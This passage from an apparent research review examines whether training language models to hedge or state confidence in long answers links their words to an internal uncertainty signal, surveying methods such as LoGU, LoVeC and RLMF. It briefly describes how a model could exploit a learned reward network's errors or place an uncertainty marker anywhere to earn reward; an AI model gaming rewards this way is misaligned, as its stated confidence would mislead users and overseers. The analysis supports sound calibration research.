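This complicates a simple contrast between honest base models and chatbots shaped by raters. Preference training may help a model report something unusual in its activations while also making it hedge less in ordinary answers. But results on the detection task don't directly show what hedges reflect, and they don't even generalize to every similar task, since Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo's base model could already locate an altered sentence.

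Existing comparisons of hedges use answers of up to about 250 tokens or requested scores. Gani and colleagues compare long reasoning traces, but they study training on another model's traces, not preference training. Researchers could run a direct test by having every published stage of OLMo write biographies of the same people, then comparing how well each stage's hedges match its own uncertainty about each claim. A base model would probably need example biographies to follow the format. Those examples would have to contain no hedges, or hedges placed at random, because a base model readily copies patterns in its prompt.

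## Whether training connects words to the internal signal or teaches a better style

Besides correcting reward models or steering activations, developers can train a model directly to state its confidence more accurately. The model may improve by learning to use an internal signal of its own uncertainty, or by learning which kinds of questions and claims deserve a hedge, such as those about the birth dates of obscure botanists.

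These changes should generalize differently. A model that uses an internal signal should hedge sensibly on topics its training never covered and adjust its hedges as its knowledge changes, while a model that has memorized a set of doubtful topics should do neither. Success on new topics doesn't prove self-monitoring, though, because the model could be relying on a general cue, such as a rare name, that works for botanists, film directors and villages alike.

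The training target also affects what a model can learn. Some methods reward confidence in correct claims, and others reward confidence in claims the model would repeat when asked again. These targets conflict when a model is consistently wrong, because training on correctness then lowers its stated confidence in a claim it makes every time. The model can't learn this from disagreement among its own answers, but it might learn it from the subject or the type of fact.

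### Long answers trained on correctness

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model with a reward based on a reader's forecasts. The reader sees a question and the model's long answer, then assigns a probability to each possible answer. The closer these forecasts are to the truth, the higher the reward. Human readers would be too slow for training, so the researchers trained a neural network to make the forecasts. They also penalized the model for moving far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit the network's mistakes. A false claim therefore reduces the reward less if its wording leads the reader to doubt it. But the reward doesn't depend on the model's internal state, so a model could also earn it by learning which topics it tends to get wrong.

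Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, instead attached hedges to specific errors. They used GPT-4o to split a model's answers into single claims, check each claim against retrieved sources, and rewrite some of the false ones as admissions of uncertainty. They trained the model on the rewritten answers, then used direct preference optimization to make it favour these answers over versions that hedged true claims and left false ones unhedged.

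After training, the share of unhedged claims that were correct in Mistral 7B's biographies rose from 38.8% to 65.4%. Much of this gain came from leaving claims out. Unhedged false claims fell from an average of 27.9 per biography to 6.5, but the trained model expressed uncertainty about only 6.3 claims, so most of the false claims were dropped rather than hedged. Unhedged correct claims also fell, from 17.7 to 12.3, and the biographies became about a third shorter.

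The researchers checked each hedge by turning the hedged fact into a short question, and counted the hedge as accurate if the model answered wrongly. In Mistral's biographies, 80.7% of hedges were accurate after training, compared with 76.6% when the researchers only prompted the original model to hedge. On LongFact, the figures were 54.6% and 29.9%. Only hedges about specific details counted as accurate, so some of the improvement may come from more specific wording. Dates also made up 26% of the uncertainty the trained model expressed in biographies, which suggests it may partly have learned to hedge a type of fact.

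One experiment by Yang and colleagues bears on whether a model's hedges depend on its own knowledge. They trained Llama 3 8B on data built from Mistral's errors. Across three datasets, the share of accurate hedges was only 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points lower than after training on Llama's own errors. They interpret the drop as evidence that uncertainty is specific to each model, but its small size suggests that Llama could learn most of its hedging equally well from another model's mistakes. This could mean that Llama learned a general habit, or that the two models lack many of the same facts.

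Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. Their reward is

r = λ · mean[ 1 + (f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)) / R ],

where f is the sentence's judged correctness and c is the stated confidence, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ and R are constants. The logarithm makes confident errors expensive. For a false sentence, a confidence of 0.9 costs about 22 times as much as a confidence of 0.1. In one version, the researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

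Llama 3 8B was trained with GRPO on questions about people, places and things that real users had asked chatbots about. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.01–0.09 to 0.63–0.69 on held-out questions of this kind, on biographies and on long answers from PopQA. LUQ, a method that compares repeated answers, reached 0.57–0.64 and took about 20 times as long to run.

This is the clearest improvement in long factual answers, but all three datasets ask a model to describe a named subject, so the model could use a cue such as how well known the subject is. The trained model also did nearly as well when it scored sentences in a fixed text, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.65. It can therefore produce its scores by reading finished sentences, which doesn't show that a model could place an "I think" before a claim. Combining the scores with LUQ raised the correlation by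 about 0.05 on average, so the scores contain information that sampling consistency does not, though this could be knowledge of the topic.

### Answers trained on sampling consistency

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a training method that needs no reference answers. The researchers had a model answer 5,654 PopQA questions ten times each and measured the sampling consistency of every answer. They added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "possible" for a consistency between 0.40 and 0.55 or "likely" for one between 0.55 and 0.70, and then trained the model on its own hedged answers. Nearly all of these answers contained a single claim.

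This raised the cMFG of three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. These scores alone don't show that the hedges follow consistency, because a model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75. But OLMo 2 13B, which scored 0.78, used hedges ranging from "impossible" (34% of answers) to "certain" (2%). If it had assigned the same mix of hedges to answers at random, it would have scored only about 0.63, so its hedges must follow consistency or something related to it. The model did almost as well on two other sets of factual questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77.

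OLMo's sampled answers are better evidence of a link to the internal signal. When asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, OLMo usually named Woody Allen and called this "very likely" or "quite likely". In one sample it gave an invented name and called it "almost impossible". The question was the same each time, so neither its topic nor its obscurity can explain the difference. The hedges come before the name, so the model may choose a name that fits the hedge rather than the reverse. Either way, it needs some information about which names it is likely to give. Readers would still find it strange for a model to give an answer it calls almost impossible.

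The researchers also tried putting the hedge in a separate sentence after the answer, but this scored lower, between 0.59 and 0.73. This version should have had an advantage if the models had learned to report a stored evaluation of the finished answer. The researchers suggest that hedges inside the sentence are more natural and therefore easier to learn.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself accurately

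Liu and colleagues use sampling consistency as the target for the scores their models write after each sentence. Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), builds on GRPO. Its main reward is for scores that match the consistency of the sentences, and other rewards cover correct answers, calibration and format.

RLMF also has the model predict how faithful its scores are. If F is the share of sentences whose score lies close enough to their consistency, and P is the model's prediction of that share, the accuracy of its self-judgement is

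Z = 1 − (P − F)².

The learning signal, or advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. Let f be the answer's faithfulness reward, o the sum of its other rewards, and f̄ and ō the averages for the group of sampled answers. The advantage is

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄)(1 + Z) if f is above average,

A = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) otherwise.

Suppose an answer's faithfulness reward is 0.2 above average and 80% of its scores are faithful. If the model predicts 80%, Z is 1 and faithfulness contributes 0.4 to the advantage. If it predicts 20%, Z is 0.64 and the contribution is about 0.33. Z affects only answers with above-average faithfulness, so an accurate self-judgement can't help an unfaithful answer.

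The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics, science and unanswerable questions. The average cMFG\* rose from 0.60 to 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 in Qwen3-8B. Without the self-judgement factor, the same training reached 0.77 in Llama and only 0.51 in Qwen. Training on three other datasets, one of them mathematical, gave averages of 0.80 or 0.81. For comparison, GPT-5 averaged 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with a *MetaFaith* prompt.

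This is broader transfer than in the other studies, and it is evidence that the models didn't just learn a list of topics from PopQA. The result is harder to interpret because a separate, earlier stage had already taught the models the output format across tasks. The factor 1 + Z also complicates it by giving extra weight to every answer with above-average faithfulness, even if the self-judgement is poor. The comparison with ordinary training therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from accurate self-judgement and how much from the extra weight.

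A habit of giving moderate scores can't explain the results on PopQA, where the trained models were about equally faithful at all levels of internal confidence. The averages for the other nine datasets are weaker evidence against such a habit.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, chooses the hedges for the trained model. It converts the scores into words using a table of suitable phrases and rewrites the answer so that it reads smoothly. The hedged answers had average cMFG\* scores of 0.82 and 0.83, so the conversion lost little faithfulness. This arrangement avoids a weakness that Liu and Cohan found in models' own hedges. Larger models used each phrase at a more stable level of internal confidence, but they were no better at using different phrases for different levels. However, the success of the conversion doesn't show whether a model would write "I think" in the right places by itself.

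### Two signals in predictions of accuracy

If a model learns to predict its own accuracy, a study can test what the prediction follows when accuracy and consistency differ. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten open models and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy as the probability a model gave to the correct option and consistency as

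C = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy over the options and M is their number. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of three others 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.01 if the right answer is among those three, but its consistency is 0.88.

The researchers trained each model, together with a linear probe, to predict this accuracy before it answered. They kept whole topics out of training, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology might be tested on ophthalmology. Before training, the models' stated percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation for the probe's predictions reached 0.73.

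On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy on many questions that it consistently answered wrong. On a held-out type of arithmetic problem, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). These problems were easy multiplications that closely resembled the training problems.

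The researchers tested every trained model on all the datasets to see whether this similarity mattered. For each model, the table gives the correlation between its predictions and accuracy minus the correlation between its predictions and consistency, so a negative value means the predictions correlate more with consistency. The last column is for models trained with the probe halfway through the layers.

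| Trained on | Tested on | Probe at the end | Probe halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Science or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

A model trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. For individual questions, predictions made at the end of the network were also closer to consistency when the question was less like the training data. Consistency tracking appeared early in training, while accuracy tracking developed later and stayed limited to questions like the training data.

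Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model uses how concentrated its own answers are. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, like that of an observer who has seen which topics a model gets wrong. The halfway probe supports this distinction, because consistency tracking survived there while accuracy tracking almost disappeared. Consistency tracking therefore can't simply be a copy of the output probabilities at the end of the network.

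One signal transfers and another doesn't, which fits the test at the start of this section. The transferable signal might still be a good estimate of how hard a question looks, since the study did not check whether another model could predict the same consistency from the question alone. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, and the confidence came from a probe rather than from the models' words, so the study shows what a model can learn about its answers but not whether it would use this when it writes.

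### A training set without low confidence

Training on an informative target can still fail if the examples don't vary enough. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state better confidence percentages, with a preregistered plan and stopping rule. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the paper's title, this target measures correctness rather than consistency, since giving the same wrong answer ten times would produce a target of 5%.

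The plan included only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%. The model learned to report high confidence almost everywhere. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, so the experiment ended under the registered rule.

Training worked after the other 893 questions were put back, a change that was not part of the plan. The resulting model reached an AUROC of 0.774 on new trivia questions, compared with 0.701 for token entropy in the original model. It almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and its answers were correct 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Training with the same targets shuffled between questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format.

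However, the shuffled control can't distinguish self-monitoring from a better style. Shuffling breaks the targets' link to any feature of the question as well as to the model's knowledge. The model may have learned to recognize the questions it always gets right by their features. On MMLU, which it had not seen in training, its AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Such weak transfer would be expected if the model had learned features of trivia questions, although the change to multiple-choice questions may also have contributed.

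### A final score or a marker during reasoning

Training can also affect when a model expresses doubt. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a confidence score given after the answer with a special marker the model writes during its reasoning when it is uncertain.

For the final score, a stated confidence p earns 2p − p² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. If the chance of being correct is q, the expected reward is

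q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²,

which is highest when p equals q. The reward therefore favours accurate confidence, and it also rises as answers improve.

On factual questions, this training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy changed only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with the same accuracy that stated 35.8% confidence every time would get 0.230, so the trained model learned both to lower its confidence and to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

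The reward for the marker depends on whether the final answer is correct:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

If an answer has probability q of being correct, its expected reward is 7q − 2 without a marker and 3.5q with one, so the marker gives a higher expected reward when q is below about 57%. On a development set, the marker and an added probe together flagged 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% for the untrained model.

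Accuracy also rose after training, from 17.7% to 28.5% across six datasets, but better formatting can account for the whole gain. The researchers used the final answer line to judge correctness, and the share of responses with a proper one rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Among those responses, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after it.

Guo and colleagues describe the marker as a flag for risky steps. The reward includes a penalty for using it more than twice but doesn't depend on where it appears, so a model could earn the same reward by writing it at any point in its reasoning about a difficult question. The researchers found that the first markers were spread throughout the responses, which shows that the model doesn't wait until the end to write one, but not that the markers fall on the mistaken steps.

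They also compared activations before and after training. At the final score, the structure of the activations hardly changed in any layer, but at the marker it changed increasingly in the late layers. They conclude that the final score uses information the model already had, while the marker requires a new internal state. The first conclusion is plausible, but the existing information could be about the question's difficulty as well as the model's uncertainty. The changes in the late layers could simply come from learning to write an unfamiliar marker.

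### What the gains depend on

The strongest evidence of a link to internal state comes from training on sampling consistency. OLMo hedged differently on different answers to the same question, which is hard to explain as a learned response to topics, and RLMF worked on tasks far from its training data. Topic knowledge could more easily explain the results from LoGU and LoVeC, because their rewards depend on correctness and their tests resemble their training data. Most of the evidence on long factual answers also comes from these two methods.

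A version of LoGU's exchange between models would help separate the explanations. Researchers could train Llama to match Mistral's sampling consistency, then test its confidence on claims where the two models' consistency differs. If Llama's confidence followed Mistral's consistency, it would have learned which questions warrant confidence. If it followed Llama's own consistency, the training would have used an internal signal even though the targets came from another model.

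None of these studies tested whether a model's stated confidence updates when it learns new facts. After confidence training, a developer could teach the model Velling's birth date without repeating that training. If the model still hedged the date, it would have learned where it used to make mistakes, and each update to its knowledge would make its hedges less reliable.
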